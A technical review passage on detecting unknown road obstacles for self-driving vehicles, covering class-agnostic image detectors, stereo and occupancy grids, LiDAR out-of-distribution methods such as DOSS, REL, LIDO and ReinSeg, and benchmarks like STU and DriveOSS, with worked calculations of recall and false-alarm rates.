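CODA (2022) is a dataset of rare objects that cameras recorded during real drives. According to Nekrasov and colleagues, it has 1,500 images from three driving datasets, and bounding boxes mark about 5,900 objects in them, roughly 90% of them novel. They consider these objects close to ordinary traffic and fairly common, whereas their own benchmark, OoDIS, contains more unusual ones, such as livestock and lost cargo. CODA is therefore closer than OoDIS to what a vehicle meets in a typical year. CODA's labels are public, so developers can tune a detector to them.

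For the box test on OoDIS, Nekrasov and colleagues drew boxes around the regions found by three segmentation methods. UGainS passes points from RbA's anomaly map to SAM, a general segmentation model, which outlines each object. Mask2Anomaly groups touching pixels, and U3HS groups uncertain pixels with similar features. AP and average recall both use overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%.

| Method | AP | AP at 50% overlap | Average recall | Boxes per image |
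|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 11.1% | 16.8% | 41.5% | 12.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 1.2% | 2.2% | 19.5% | 9.7 |
| U3HS | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 3.8 |

The images contain about 2.2 unknown objects on average, so UGainS produced more than five boxes per unknown object. A box that fits poorly fails the stricter overlap thresholds and lowers average recall, so an average recall of 41.5% doesn't mean that UGainS overlooked the other 58.5% of the objects.

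The same error can also lower the IoU of a box more than that of an outline. Suppose a method marks every pixel of a 10 × 10 pixel crate but also a streak one pixel high and ten pixels long beside it. The outline's IoU is 100/110, or 91%, but the box doubles in width and its IoU drops to 50%. For braking, a box that is somewhat too wide may do little harm. UGainS had an AP of 25.2% for outlines on the same images, more than twice its AP for boxes. Its lowest box AP, 8.1%, was on the obstacle track, where the objects are small.

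None of these tests uses the same measure to evaluate one detector on both household photographs and road scenes, so nobody can convert recall on COCO into recall in traffic. Many of COCO's unknown classes are food, kitchenware and sports equipment, often photographed from close up, while a road hazard may be only a few pixels wide when the vehicle has to react. Recall can change greatly with the type of image. IPOW's recall in Task 1 was 50.1% on M-OWODB but 19.9% on DIOR, a set of aerial images.

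Results on photographs can still show where a detector loses objects, as NEST's analysis of discarded boxes does, and driving detectors are worth checking for the same fault. To estimate how many hazards a vehicle would miss, engineers need to measure recall at each distance, at a fixed rate of false boxes, on road images with every object in the lane labelled.

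## Finding objects without naming them

A vehicle can steer around a mattress if its software locates the mattress, even without identifying it. Class-agnostic methods therefore look for anything that has the outline of an object or takes up space on the road. Some rely on what objects generally look like, others on the road around them or on geometry.

### The Object Localization Network

Kim, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify*, removed the object-or-background classifiers from Faster R-CNN. Their Object Localization Network (OLN) instead estimates how well each candidate box fits an object. Its first stage estimates centredness. For a location at distances l, r, t and b from the left, right, top and bottom of an object's box,

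centredness = √(min(l, r) / max(l, r) × min(t, b) / max(t, b)).

The middle of the box scores 1. A location 20 pixels from the left side, 80 from the right and halfway up scores √(0.25 × 1), or 0.5. The second stage refines the box and estimates its IoU with the object's true box. OLN then ranks the boxes by

score = √(estimated centredness × estimated IoU).

Estimates of 0.5 and 0.8 give a score of 0.63.

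OLN learns centredness only from candidates that overlap a labelled box with an IoU above 0.3, using 256 per image. An unlabelled traffic cone normally overlaps no labelled box, so it doesn't enter the loss. Training an ordinary detector would lower the cone's score, but training OLN neither lowers nor raises it. OLN finds the cone only if what it learned about boxes around cars and people also applies to cones.

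Kim and colleagues trained on COCO photographs with labels for the 20 PASCAL VOC classes and measured average recall on the other 60 classes. The table gives the results in per cent for three limits on the number of boxes per image.

| Method | 10 boxes | 100 boxes | 300 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 11.7 | 25.5 | 34.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, withheld objects not used as background | 13.3 | 28.7 | 36.9 |
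| OLN with classifiers added to both stages | 13.3 | 26.5 | 33.8 |
| OLN | 17.7 | 32.7 | 38.1 |

In the second row, removing only the training penalty raised recall at 100 boxes by 3.2 percentage points, less than half of OLN's 7.2-point lead. Much of the rest probably comes from learning box quality instead of a yes-or-no decision, since adding classifiers to OLN removed most of its advantage. With 1,000 boxes, OLN's lead shrank to 2.9 points (45.1% against 42.2%), so Faster R-CNN evidently boxes many of the withheld objects but ranks them too low to be in the top 100.

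Recall on COCO doesn't count false alarms, so Kim and colleagues also labelled every object in 109 images of cluttered bins from a robot-arm dataset. On those images, OLN had an AP of 24.6%, compared with 10.7% for Faster R-CNN. They did not test OLN on driving images.

### From photographs to streets

OLN still learns only from labelled objects, so it can depend too much on their colours and textures. Huang, Geiger and Zhang (2022) expect a detector trained on cars to find trucks but probably not sandwiches. Their paper, *GOOD*, uses existing networks to turn each photograph into maps of depth and surface direction, and trains an OLN-style detector on these maps. The detector's best one to three boxes around unlabelled objects then become extra labels for training a second detector on colour images. When people were the only labelled class, this raised average recall on the other COCO classes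 by 5 percentage points over the best earlier method.

*Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) keeps the classifier but changes the background it learns from. The method, LDET, takes a patch one eighth of a photograph's width and height, enlarges it, and pastes the photograph's labelled objects onto it. Such a small patch rarely contains a recognisable object, so the detector can learn what background looks like without learning to ignore unlabelled objects. LDET also trains the detector to outline labelled objects in the original photographs, which helps it work on real scenes.

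On withheld COCO classes, LDET reached an average recall at 100 boxes of 30.8%, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary Mask R-CNN. The gain was much smaller on street images, where recall rose from 11.1% to 14.0% when the models were trained on eight Cityscapes classes and tested on 35 Mapillary Vistas classes. The 35 classes include vehicles, so these figures don't measure recall on unknown objects alone. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* attributes the low recall to the lack of variety in the eight training classes, which are all people and vehicles. In one street image, LDET found a baby carriage but missed a dog.

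Rare objects from real drives are also hard to detect. The best average recall on *CODA* (2022) was 12.8%, in a comparison that included ordinary detectors and class-agnostic proposal networks.

### Prompting a general segmentation model

A promptable segmentation model takes an image and a prompt, such as a point, and outlines whatever the prompt indicates without classifying it. SAM learned from more than a billion outlines in 11 million images. A point on a wheel could refer to the wheel or the whole car, so SAM produces three candidate outlines for each point. SAM can outline a mattress, but it also outlines windows and patches of road, so another method has to select the outlines that matter.

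Nekrasov, Hermans and colleagues (2023), in *UGainS*, place point prompts for SAM where RbA's anomaly score is high. They choose 50 of the flagged pixels, each as far as possible from those already chosen, so small regions are more likely to get a prompt. SAM outlines an object at each point, and UGainS gives each object the average RbA score of its pixels. After removing duplicates, UGainS adds these scores to the original anomaly map.

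On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, this raised pixel AP from 75.6% to 80.1%. The next table compares ways of placing the prompts, using AP for separately outlined objects. All three rows use RbA to score the outlines.

| Prompts | Object AP |
|---|---|
| One point on each unknown object, taken from the test labels | 36.2% |
| 50 points in high-scoring regions (UGainS) | 29.8% |
| A regular grid of 1,024 points | 17.0% |

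Prompting in suspicious regions works much better than covering the whole image with prompts. But even perfect prompts would add only about six percentage points, so errors in the outlines and scores must also limit the result. UGainS placed at least one prompt point on 72% of the unknown objects, but only 35% of its points fell on one. Increasing the number of points from 20 to 300 lowered object AP from 30.8% to 24.4%, because the extra prompts produced false outlines along borders.

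UGainS also depends on the anomaly map. If RbA classifies a crate as road with high confidence, SAM receives no prompt there. With maximum softmax instead of RbA, object AP was only 5.6%.

In the hidden OoDIS tests, Nekrasov and colleagues found that UGainS had an AP of 34.4% for objects of 1,000 to 10,000 pixels but 8.5% for smaller ones. With the camera from the earlier examples, a 30 cm crate at 78 metres covers about 59 pixels, so it falls in the smaller group.

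### Gaps and segments in the road

Methods that start from the road don't need a general description of what an object looks like. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* treats gaps inside the outline of Mask2Former's road mask as possible obstacles, without extra training.

CLIP compares each gap with a text prompt for each of the 19 Cityscapes classes. If the best match has a confidence above 0.8, the method treats the gap as a known object. Otherwise it gives the gap an anomaly score of 0.99. Outside these gaps, the method keeps the scores from Maskomaly, the mask method it builds on.

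On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, adding the road check to Maskomaly raised AP from 17.2% to 67.4% and lowered FPR95 from 35.7% to 11.2%. Adding general prompts, such as "an unexpected object on the road", raised AP further to 75.0%. On SMIYC's validation sets, AP rose from 88.5% to 93.2% for the obstacle images and fell from 94.1% to 92.8% for the anomaly images, but these sets contain only 30 and 10 images, respectively.

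The method may miss obstacles that Mask2Former labels as road, as well as obstacles at the edge of the road that leave a notch in the road's outline instead of a hole inside it.

Shoeb and colleagues instead use SAM to outline everything and then classify each segment as road or obstacle. They represent each segment with 2,048 numbers from inside SAM and compare it with 10,000 road segments and 10,000 obstacle segments recorded by a test vehicle. If a segment's average similarity is 0.84 to its five nearest obstacle examples and 0.70 to its five nearest road examples, the ratio is 1.2. Any segment with a ratio of at least 1 counts as an obstacle. This rule avoids tuning a threshold on validation images. It doesn't account for how rare obstacles are, so it flags more segments as obstacles, which they accept for the sake of safety.

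On Lost and Found, the method's average F1 was about 11 percentage points above the next best method's. On average, 95.9% of a predicted region lay on a real obstacle. On SMIYC's obstacle track, the method led UNO only slightly, with 78.4% against 77.7%.

The weakness is in the first step, where SAM gave more than 5% of the Lost and Found obstacles no segment of their own. The method then counts those obstacles as road. Small objects can lie between the grid points used as prompts. A 32 × 32 grid on an image of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels has points 64 pixels apart horizontally and 32 vertically. An object eight pixels wide and high, about the size of the crate at 78 metres, has only a 3% chance of containing a grid point. Shoeb and colleagues point out that prompting only in uncertain regions, as UGainS does, could help with small objects but would miss any obstacle that the first network confidently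 labels as road.

### Height above the road, stixels and occupancy grids

Geometry can reveal a crate even if it has exactly the same colour and texture as asphalt. Stereo vision uses two cameras side by side. A nearby point shifts more between their images than a distant one, and this shift, the disparity, is

d = f × B / Z,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and Z the distance to the point. On a flat road, each image row has one expected disparity. The top of an upright object is closer than the road that would otherwise appear in the same row. For cameras at height H and an object of height h, its disparity exceeds the expected value by

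(f × B / Z) × (h / H).

Suppose the focal length f is 2,000 pixels, the cameras are 0.3 metres apart and 1.5 metres above the road, and the software measures disparity to within half a pixel. At 78 metres, the disparity of a crate 30 cm high differs from the road's by 1.5 pixels, which is enough to detect it. For a plank 5 cm high, the difference is only 0.26 pixels. It reaches half a pixel at 40 metres, which is too close for a car at 100 km/h to stop in time.

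Holes are even harder to find. At 30 metres, the line of sight from these cameras drops only 5 cm per metre, so they see at most the top 5 cm of the far wall of a one-metre-long pothole. A rope lying straight across the lane is hard to locate for a different reason. The software matches points along image rows, and the rope looks much the same all along its length, so many positions match equally well.

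Stereo also needs exact calibration, and Shoeb and colleagues note that vibration can move the cameras independently. A dip or rise missing from the software's model of the road can look like an object or hide one.

Stixels simplify the stereo result into narrow upright strips of the image, each with a bottom edge, a top edge and one distance. From the bottom of an image column to the top, disparity falls steadily along the road but stays nearly constant on an upright surface. With the cameras described above, a mattress standing on its side 20 metres away becomes a row of stixels with a disparity of about 30 pixels and no class label. Flat debris has too little upright surface to form a stixel, and an object narrower than the strip can blend into whatever is behind it. Stixels that represent only road and upright surfaces also cannot represent a hole.

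An occupancy grid divides the space around the vehicle into cells and estimates the probability that something fills each cell. Measurements can come from stereo cameras, LiDAR or radar. If a new measurement implies a probability p, a common rule is

new odds = old odds × p / (1 − p),

where the odds are the probability of "filled" divided by the probability of "empty". A cell that starts at 0.5 has odds of 1. Three measurements with p = 0.7 raise the odds to 12.7 and the probability to 0.93. The planner can then avoid the cell, whatever is in it.

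The size of the cells limits what the grid can show. If a cell 20 cm high already contains the road surface, a 5 cm plank in it doesn't change the cell's state. A thin cable may produce three hits, each with p = 0.7, while three other laser pulses pass beside it, each with p = 0.3. The cell's occupancy probability then returns to 0.5. Holes lie below the road, so a grid that marks only filled space above it doesn't show them.

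Cameras can fill some of these gaps, because a plank or a pothole often looks different from asphalt even when its height is hard to measure.

### Manhole covers, shadows and harmless bags

A method that looks for objects in general may also report things that a vehicle can ignore. OLN boxed the head and handle of a cleaning brush as two objects, and LDET boxed a figure drawn on a wall. On a road, similar errors would be boxes around manhole covers, shadows, the wheels of parked cars and empty plastic bags. These tests didn't count such errors on roads, so they don't show how often a class-agnostic detector would make a car brake unnecessarily.

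Engineers can keep fewer boxes, but this lowers recall. Limiting OLN to 10 boxes instead of 100 reduced its average recall on withheld COCO classes from 32.7% to 17.7%.

They can also bring back part of the classifier. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Trained Proposal Networks for the Open World*, found that relying on box quality alone often lowers recall on known classes. Their detector combines two scores:

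score = λ × classifier score + (1 − λ) × box quality.

Suppose a crate has a classifier score of 0.1 and a box quality of 0.7. Its combined score is 0.58 with λ = 0.2 and 0.22 with λ = 0.8. A high λ favours objects that resemble the known classes, so it can remove both false alarms and real unknown objects. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that the right balance depends on the application, since a robot may need to find light switches while a ship detector should ignore buildings on the shore.

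In *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background*, Singh, Jones and colleagues (2025) train a proposal network not to detect objects in regions their method identifies as background. This could reduce false alarms on plain surfaces. But if the method mistakes an unlabelled cone for background, it penalises the network for detecting the cone, just as ordinary training does.

*Open world Instance Segmentation* (2024) groups partial outlines into whole objects and reports better results than OLN. A vehicle may not need this grouping for a crate in its lane, because two boxes on one crate still show that the lane is blocked. Parts of known objects, such as a car's wheels, cause more trouble. Software could discard every unknown box inside a car's box, but that would also discard a crate standing in front of the car.

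A minimum height removes manhole covers and shadows, much as the depth check by Varghese and colleagues does. But a limit of 10 cm, for example, would also remove the 5 cm plank and every pothole.

An empty bag passes the height test because it has an outline and fills space. Before driving over it, the vehicle needs evidence that the bag is light and soft, which requires some form of classification. If a class-agnostic method finds 90% of dangerous objects and a second network wrongly classifies 5% of those as harmless, recall falls to 85.5%. The planner could instead slow the vehicle for every bag, which keeps recall at 90% but adds unnecessary braking.

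## Finding unknown objects in LiDAR point clouds

LiDAR measures the shape and position of an object such as a crate, day or night, without stereo matching or a network's depth estimate. Paint and shadows on the asphalt add no height to the point cloud. However, a scan contains very few points on most hazards and a great many on everything else.

### Few points and familiar shapes

The Ouster OS1-128 sensor recorded both main test sets in this section. It spreads 128 laser beams over a vertical angle of 45 degrees, so neighbouring beams are about 0.35 degrees apart. The table shows how many points land on a crate 30 cm wide and high, assuming the same spacing horizontally.

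| Distance | Gap between beams | Average number of points on the crate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 cm | 24 |
| 20 m | 12 cm | 6 |
| 30 m | 19 cm | 3 |
| 50 m | 31 cm | 1 |
| 78 m | 48 cm | 0.4 |

A car travelling at 100 km/h has to start reacting to the crate at 78 metres, where more than half of the scans would contain no point on it.

Unknown objects with many LiDAR points can still resemble known classes. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, found that networks commonly labelled large unknown objects as pedestrians or vehicles. In one scan, a network labelled a chair on the road "other vehicle" with high certainty. They point out that unknown objects often appear in familiar surroundings, which encourages networks to confidently assign them a known class.

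### Grouping points into objects

A simple way to find objects without classifying them is to delete the ground and group the remaining points by distance. *Learning to Optimally Segment Point Clouds* (2019) starts with scans whose background has been removed and uses a network to help group the remaining points. But deleting the ground can also delete hazards. Nekrasov and colleagues found that the ground-removal program Patchwork++ worked well near the vehicle, but at longer distances and on uneven terrain it often labeled objects as ground or ground as objects. Its settings were also hard to adapt to each landscape.

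OSIS, a method from 2019, trains a network to produce similar feature vectors for points on the same object. Points that match a known object or surface receive its label, and a clustering algorithm groups the rest into unknown objects.

The right distance limit for grouping points varies from scene to scene, so *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024) classifies the points and then groups them at six limits, from about 1.25 metres down to 0.32. Two boxes 0.65 metres apart form one group at a limit of 0.70 metres and two groups at 0.59. The larger and smaller groups form a tree from which the method can choose.

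Nekrasov and colleagues object that OSIS and similar methods rely on the void regions of the training data containing unknown objects. A vehicle may meet objects that never appeared in those regions, and such methods did poorly on them in earlier tests on images.

### Adding an "unknown" output

REAL, a method from 2022, adds extra outputs called redundancy classifiers to a closed-set network. These outputs score a point as unknown. To train them, REAL makes artificial unknown objects by resizing known ones, for example by shrinking a car.

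Resizing disturbs the pattern of the laser points. Suppose a car has 400 points and REAL halves its size in every direction. The smaller car still has 400 points, but the sensor would record only about 100 on a real object of that size at the same distance. The network could learn to detect the excess density instead of an unfamiliar shape. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Novel Decomposed Feature-Oriented Framework for Open-Set Semantic Segmentation on LiDAR Data* that this disturbance affects REAL's results.

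APF (2023) uses artificial features instead of artificial objects. One part of the method learns a prototype, a typical feature vector, for each known class. Another part generates the artificial features and learns to distinguish them from the features of known classes. Deng and colleagues object that this adversarial training is unstable.

Their own method, DOSS, divides the work between two decoders that share an encoder. The encoder sorts the points into small blocks of space, called voxels, and computes features for each one. One decoder assigns known classes, while the other learns to give known voxels long feature vectors and all others short ones. If f is a voxel's vector from this second decoder, the main loss is

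max(η − |f|², 0) for known voxels

|f|² for all others.

With η = 2, a known voxel whose vector has a squared length of 0.5 has a loss of 1.5, so training lengthens the vector. If the voxel is not known, the same vector gives a loss of 0.5, and training shortens it. At test time, DOSS marks a voxel as unknown if the largest number in its vector is below a threshold.

Deng and colleagues tested DOSS on two driving datasets. They withheld one class from SemanticKITTI ("other vehicle") and four from nuScenes, including traffic cones and trailers. The last column gives mean IoU for the known classes of SemanticKITTI.

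| Method | AP, SemanticKITTI | AP, nuScenes | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 5.2% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| REAL | 20.8% | 21.2% | 57.8% |
| APF | 36.1% | – | 57.3% |
| DOSS | 50.6% | 51.8% | 57.0% |

DOSS's high AP for unknown objects comes far more from its loss on vector length than from its second decoder. Adding this loss to the two losses for known classes raised AP from 17.0% to 49.7%. A version with one decoder and two separate output layers also reached 51.8% on nuScenes. With one decoder and one output layer for both tasks, AP was slightly higher, at 52.6%, but mean IoU for known classes fell from 57.9% to 29.9%. Separating the tasks therefore mainly protects the labeling of known classes.

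That loss needs examples of voxels outside the known classes. Deng and colleagues say they did not train on data from the withheld classes. But the formula shortens the vector of every voxel without a known label, so if withheld objects stayed in the training scans, the network would learn to reject the objects later used to test it.

### Raised road points and class prototypes

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make artificial unknown objects from road points. Their method, REL, picks a patch of road points with a radius of 25 to 75 cm, pulls the farther points towards the sensor and lifts each point by a random 25 to 75 cm. This produces a compact lump with a plausible point density for its distance. Training on unlabelled points instead of these lumps reduced AP on the STU validation set from 10.7% to 1.5%.

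REL gives each point two logits per known class, one for the class and one against it. With positive logits z⁺ and negative logits z⁻, the anomaly score is

log(exp(z₁⁻) + … + exp(z_K⁻)) − log(exp(z₁⁺) + … + exp(z_K⁺)).

If the positive logits are 3, 1 and 0 and the negative ones are 4, 2 and 0, the score is 4.14 − 3.17, or 0.97. A score above zero means the network assigns more probability to the negative outputs. REL had an FPR95 of 9.6% on the validation set, compared with 20.7% for the older energy loss with fixed limits trained on the same artificial lumps.

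*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) presents LIDO, a method that doesn't need artificial unknown objects. LIDO builds a prototype for each known class by averaging the features of correctly labelled training points, giving more weight to points with confident predictions. Training pulls each class's features towards its prototype. As in DOSS, a loss trains a second output layer to produce long feature vectors for known points, but LIDO leaves unlabelled points out of this loss.

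At test time, LIDO multiplies two measurements from the first output layer. One is the distance to the nearest prototype, 1 minus the cosine similarity. The other is the softmax entropy, scaled to a maximum of 1. LIDO then rescales the products so that the highest is 1. The second output layer contributes

max(0, 1 − |f|² / 5),

and the final score is the average of the two parts. Suppose a point on a chair has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the nearest prototype and an entropy of 0.5. The product is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which becomes 0.5 if the highest product is 0.4. If the squared length of its other vector is 2, the second part is 0.6, and the final score is 0.55. A road point with a similarity of 0.98, an entropy of 0.05 and a squared length of 6 scores almost zero.

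Combining the two parts raises AP but does not give the lowest FPR95. On the STU validation set, the first part alone had an AP of 14.8% and the second 16.7%, while combining them by averaging gave 27.5%. A simpler version, with only the prototype loss and the cosine distance, had a lower FPR95 than the full method (24.8% against 34.9%), but its AP was only 1.9%.

### Withheld classes and objects absent from training

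A withheld class such as "other vehicle" is a weak test because it resembles the known classes. The motorcycles and bicycles in BDD-Anomaly have the same weakness. A staged bucket or surfboard that appears in no training scan is a fairer test of whether a method can detect an unexpected hazard.

*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and REL each use both kinds of test. They treat "other structure" and "other object" as unknown in SemanticKITTI, and use staged objects in STU. The table gives the AP and FPR95 percentages reported by Li and colleagues.

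| Method | SemanticKITTI, withheld classes | STU, hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 53.9 / 47.6 | 0.95 / 81.5 |
| RbA | 55.2 / 100 | 0.81 / 100 |
| REL | 67.3 / 18.7 | 10.2 / 21.7 |

Some of the large fall in AP must come from the rarity of unknown points, which make up a tiny share of STU. FPR95 doesn't depend on that share, and it hardly changed for REL but rose from 47.6% to 81.5% for the maximum logit. The staged objects therefore seem harder for a network without outlier training, though perhaps much less so than the fall in AP suggests.

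Even results from two tests with withheld classes may not be comparable. Li and colleagues list REAL and APF beside REL, and their figures for APF, an AP of 36.1% and an AUROC of 85.6%, are identical to those Deng and colleagues report with "other vehicle" as the unknown class. The comparison with REL therefore probably mixes results on different unknown objects.

### STU

STU has 70 sequences with unknown objects, 19 for validation and 51 for a hidden test. Nekrasov and colleagues staged 68 of them with objects such as buckets, ladders, chairs and stuffed animals, and found the other two in ordinary traffic. They checked the miscellaneous objects in the training data to avoid overlap with the unknown ones. Objects such as rubbish bins, which may have appeared unlabelled in training, don't count in the scoring.

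The annotators labelled objects up to 150 metres away, but the scoring stops at 50 metres because the SemanticKITTI training labels stop there. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 50 metres from about 78 km/h, so STU doesn't test the range needed on a motorway. The scoring also requires at least five points per object, and by the earlier calculation, a 30 cm crate drops below that at about 22 metres.

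These are the results on the hidden test. The first five methods use Mask4Former-3D, a mask network for point clouds.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 61.5% | 82.4% | 0.11% |
| RbA | 66.4% | 100% | 0.81% |
| Maximum logit | 84.5% | 81.5% | 0.95% |
| Void classifier | 86.0% | 78.6% | 3.92% |
| Deep ensemble | 86.7% | 58.05% | 5.17% |
| REL | 96.3% | 21.7% | 10.17% |
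| LIDO | 93.7% | 34.3% | 14.99% |

The ensemble of three networks was the best of the original baselines, although an ensemble had been among the worst methods on the SMIYC images. Nekrasov and colleagues think each network labels unknown objects as known with high confidence, but that the networks choose different known classes. RbA relies on unknown points getting low scores for every known class, and its FPR95 of 100% suggests that more than 5% of the unknown points were assigned to some known class with full confidence.

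LIDO has the highest AP in the table, ranking more unknown points near the top. REL has the lowest FPR95 and does better on the hardest unknown points. LIDO's AP is more impressive because LIDO was trained only on SemanticKITTI, while REL and the baselines were also trained on a sequence from STU's own vehicle.

LIDO's lead depends on the sensor and the scenes. Mosco and colleagues inserted computer models of objects into real scans from three other datasets, adjusting the points to match each sensor's beam pattern. With one inserted object per affected scan, LIDO beat the ensemble on scans from SemanticKITTI (10.6% AP against 6.2%) and SemanticPOSS (4.0% against 0.8%). The ensemble did better on nuScenes scans (18.3% against 6.8%), which have only 32 beams.

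The ensemble's AP on STU fell with distance, from 8.5% for points 10 to 20 metres away to 3.4% at 20 to 30 metres and 0.03% at 40 to 50 metres. The drop is partly due to there being fewer unknown points at long range, but a system that works only within 20 metres would be of little use at normal driving speeds.

Nekrasov and colleagues also counted whole objects, treating one as found if a predicted group of points overlapped it with an IoU above 50%. Their recognition score is an F1 score, so the number of false alarms can be calculated from it and recall. For every 100 unknown objects, the maximum logit found 26 with about 2,300 false alarms, the ensemble found 17 with about 200, and REL found 34 with about 450. Despite its much better ranking of points, REL produced more false alarms than the ensemble.

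LIDO is also much faster than the ensemble. On an Nvidia A40 graphics card, it took 38 milliseconds per nuScenes scan, compared with 861 milliseconds for three networks run one after another and 287 milliseconds for three run in parallel. At 100 km/h, a car travels about one metre in 38 milliseconds and 24 metres in 861 milliseconds. DOSS processed 2.58 scans per second on a laptop graphics card, or one every 11 metres at that speed.

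### DriveOSS and the false points behind a high AUROC

DriveOSS, the October 2026 dataset by Yan and colleagues, adds difficult weather and keeps the labels of known classes in scenes with unknown objects. It has 12,661 frames recorded in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. Clear scenes contain 77% of the unknown points in the test set, so the pooled results mostly reflect clear weather.

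The table shows LIDO and selected combinations of a segmentation network with a simple score. All of them use LiDAR alone.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 91.70% | 32.66% | 4.44% |
| P3Former with RbA | 89.80% | 45.94% | 3.53% |
| P3Former with maximum softmax | 26.35% | 99.50% | 0.27% |
| Mask4Former-3D with RbA | 67.91% | 100% | 12.57% |

No simple score worked well on every network. Mask4Former-3D with RbA had the highest AP, but it missed some unknown points so badly that its FPR95 was 100%. P3Former with maximum softmax had an AUROC far below the 50% expected from random scores, so its confidence was usually higher on unknown points than on known ones.

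LIDO's AUROC of 91.70% sounds like a working detector. A typical STU scan shows why it isn't one. Suppose 50 of 100,000 points lie on unknown objects:

- At 95% recall, the method flags about 48 unknown points.
- At an FPR of 32.66%, it also flags about 32,600 of the 99,950 known points.
- Only about 0.15% of the flagged points are then on unknown objects.

For half of the flagged points to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.05%.

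AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how rare unknown points are. An AUROC of 91.70% means that, on average, 8.3% of the known points rank above an unknown one, which is about 8,300 points in this scan. AUROC would stay the same if the scan contained 50,000 unknown points instead of 50, although the flags would be far more useful.

The results at a fixed threshold confirm the calculation. Yan and colleagues set LIDO's threshold to catch 95% of the unknown points in the validation scenes. On the test scenes, this threshold gave an IoU of 1.07% for the unknown class. The test frames contain about 308 unknown points each, six times as many as the example. At the same error rates and 100,000 points per frame, the expected IoU would be about 0.9%.

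Searching only the road would not remove most of LIDO's false positives. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports that, at 95% recall on the STU validation set, LIDO wrongly flagged 67.5 million known points as unknown, and 65.5 million of them were on the road surface.

### Adding cameras

A camera could help where a distant object returns only a few laser points but still covers many pixels. In a control experiment, Nekrasov and colleagues ran image methods on STU's front camera and scored them at the LiDAR points in view. RbA and UNO both reached an AP of 37.1%, far above the ensemble's 6.9% on the whole validation scans. Because the two figures cover different areas, the gap doesn't measure the exact advantage of images. The image methods' FPR95 was poor, at 75.2% for RbA and 62.3% for UNO.

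Combining the sensors in one network brought no consistent gain on DriveOSS. Yan and colleagues compared two networks, each with and without camera input. Each cell gives AUROC, FPR95 and AP in per cent, with entropy as the score.

| Network | LiDAR only | LiDAR and camera |
|---|---|---|
| LCPS | 79.8 / 47.0 / 1.4 | 78.7 / 54.4 / 1.6 |
| Mask4Former-3D | 78.4 / 98.7 / 11.0 | 66.9 / 97.1 / 7.1 |

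Camera input raised Mask4Former-3D's mean IoU for known classes by 13.5 points on scenes without unknown objects, but lowered it by 2.7 points on the test scenes. The network may have learned to rely on colours and textures that differed at the new locations. Cameras can probably add more than this test showed, because Mask4Former-3D and LCPS both used only the front image, although the vehicle had six cameras. On an RTX 4090, camera input increased Mask4Former-3D's running time from 104 to 106 milliseconds and LCPS's from 85 to 180.

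ReinSeg, published in November 2026, uses all eight STU cameras. It divides the ground around the vehicle into squares 25 cm wide and retrieves matching image information for each square that contains LiDAR points. It then adjusts the point features and passes them to LIDO's scoring formula. ReinSeg limits each adjustment to 10% of the original feature vector's length. Without this limit, AP fell from 35.7% to 18.4% and FPR95 rose from 10.6% to 77.8%.

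On the STU validation set, ReinSeg has the best AP of the methods compared here. Zhang and colleagues ran separate control experiments that show how much of the gain comes from the images.

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIDO | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| LIDO adapted to STU scans | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| Adapted LIDO with an extra module but no images | 33.0% | 11.6% |
| The same with fixed learned values in place of image features | 33.5% | 10.7% |
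| ReinSeg | 35.7% | 10.6% |

Most of the drop in FPR95 comes from adapting LIDO to scans from STU's own vehicle, using artificial outliers in feature space. Real images add about two points of AP over the fixed values and barely change FPR95. When the team supplied images from a different place on the same drive, AP fell by only 0.7 points. Zhang and colleagues call the retrieved images decisive, but their controls support a more modest benefit.

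ReinSeg takes 45.9 milliseconds per scan on an RTX 4090, compared with 30.9 for LIDO, so speed is not an obstacle, but the imbalance still is. At 95% recall, ReinSeg wrongly flags 20.6 million points in 1,960 scans. This is a third as many as LIDO, but it still averages about 10,500 false points per scan for about 42 correct ones, or about 250 to one.

These figures also come from the public validation set, which the team used to compare its design choices. Other methods did worse on the hidden test, where LIDO's AP fell from 27.5% to 15.0% and REL's FPR95 rose from 9.6% to 21.7%. ReinSeg has no hidden-test result yet, so its lead over them may shrink on new roads.

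## What vehicles in service do about unknown objects

A benchmark tests one method, but a vehicle in traffic combines several sensors, a map, a planner and often remote staff. One part of this system may detect an object that another mislabels, but the system can also fail to brake for an object that one part detected correctly. Most public evidence about complete systems comes from crash investigations and recall filings, which explain individual failures but rarely report how often they occur.

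### What companies have described

Several companies have described ways to avoid objects without identifying them. In 2022, Tesla presented a network that uses camera images to estimate which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. Mobileye has described a self-driving design with two separate perception systems, one based on cameras and the other on radar and LiDAR. Zoox's robotaxis combine cameras, radar and LiDAR with thermal cameras, and remote staff can guide a vehicle that gets stuck. Nvidia's Hyperion platform, which it supplies to carmakers, also combines several types of sensor.

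Any of these designs could detect a mattress, but a list of sensors doesn't show how often the complete system would miss one. Suppose two perception systems each miss 10% of unknown objects. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object 1% of the time. If they miss the same objects, such as thin cables, the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

Remote staff can help a car that has stopped in front of something it can't interpret. They are much less useful in an emergency, when the car has to react within a second or so. Mislabeling a mattress as road also wouldn't trigger a request for help.

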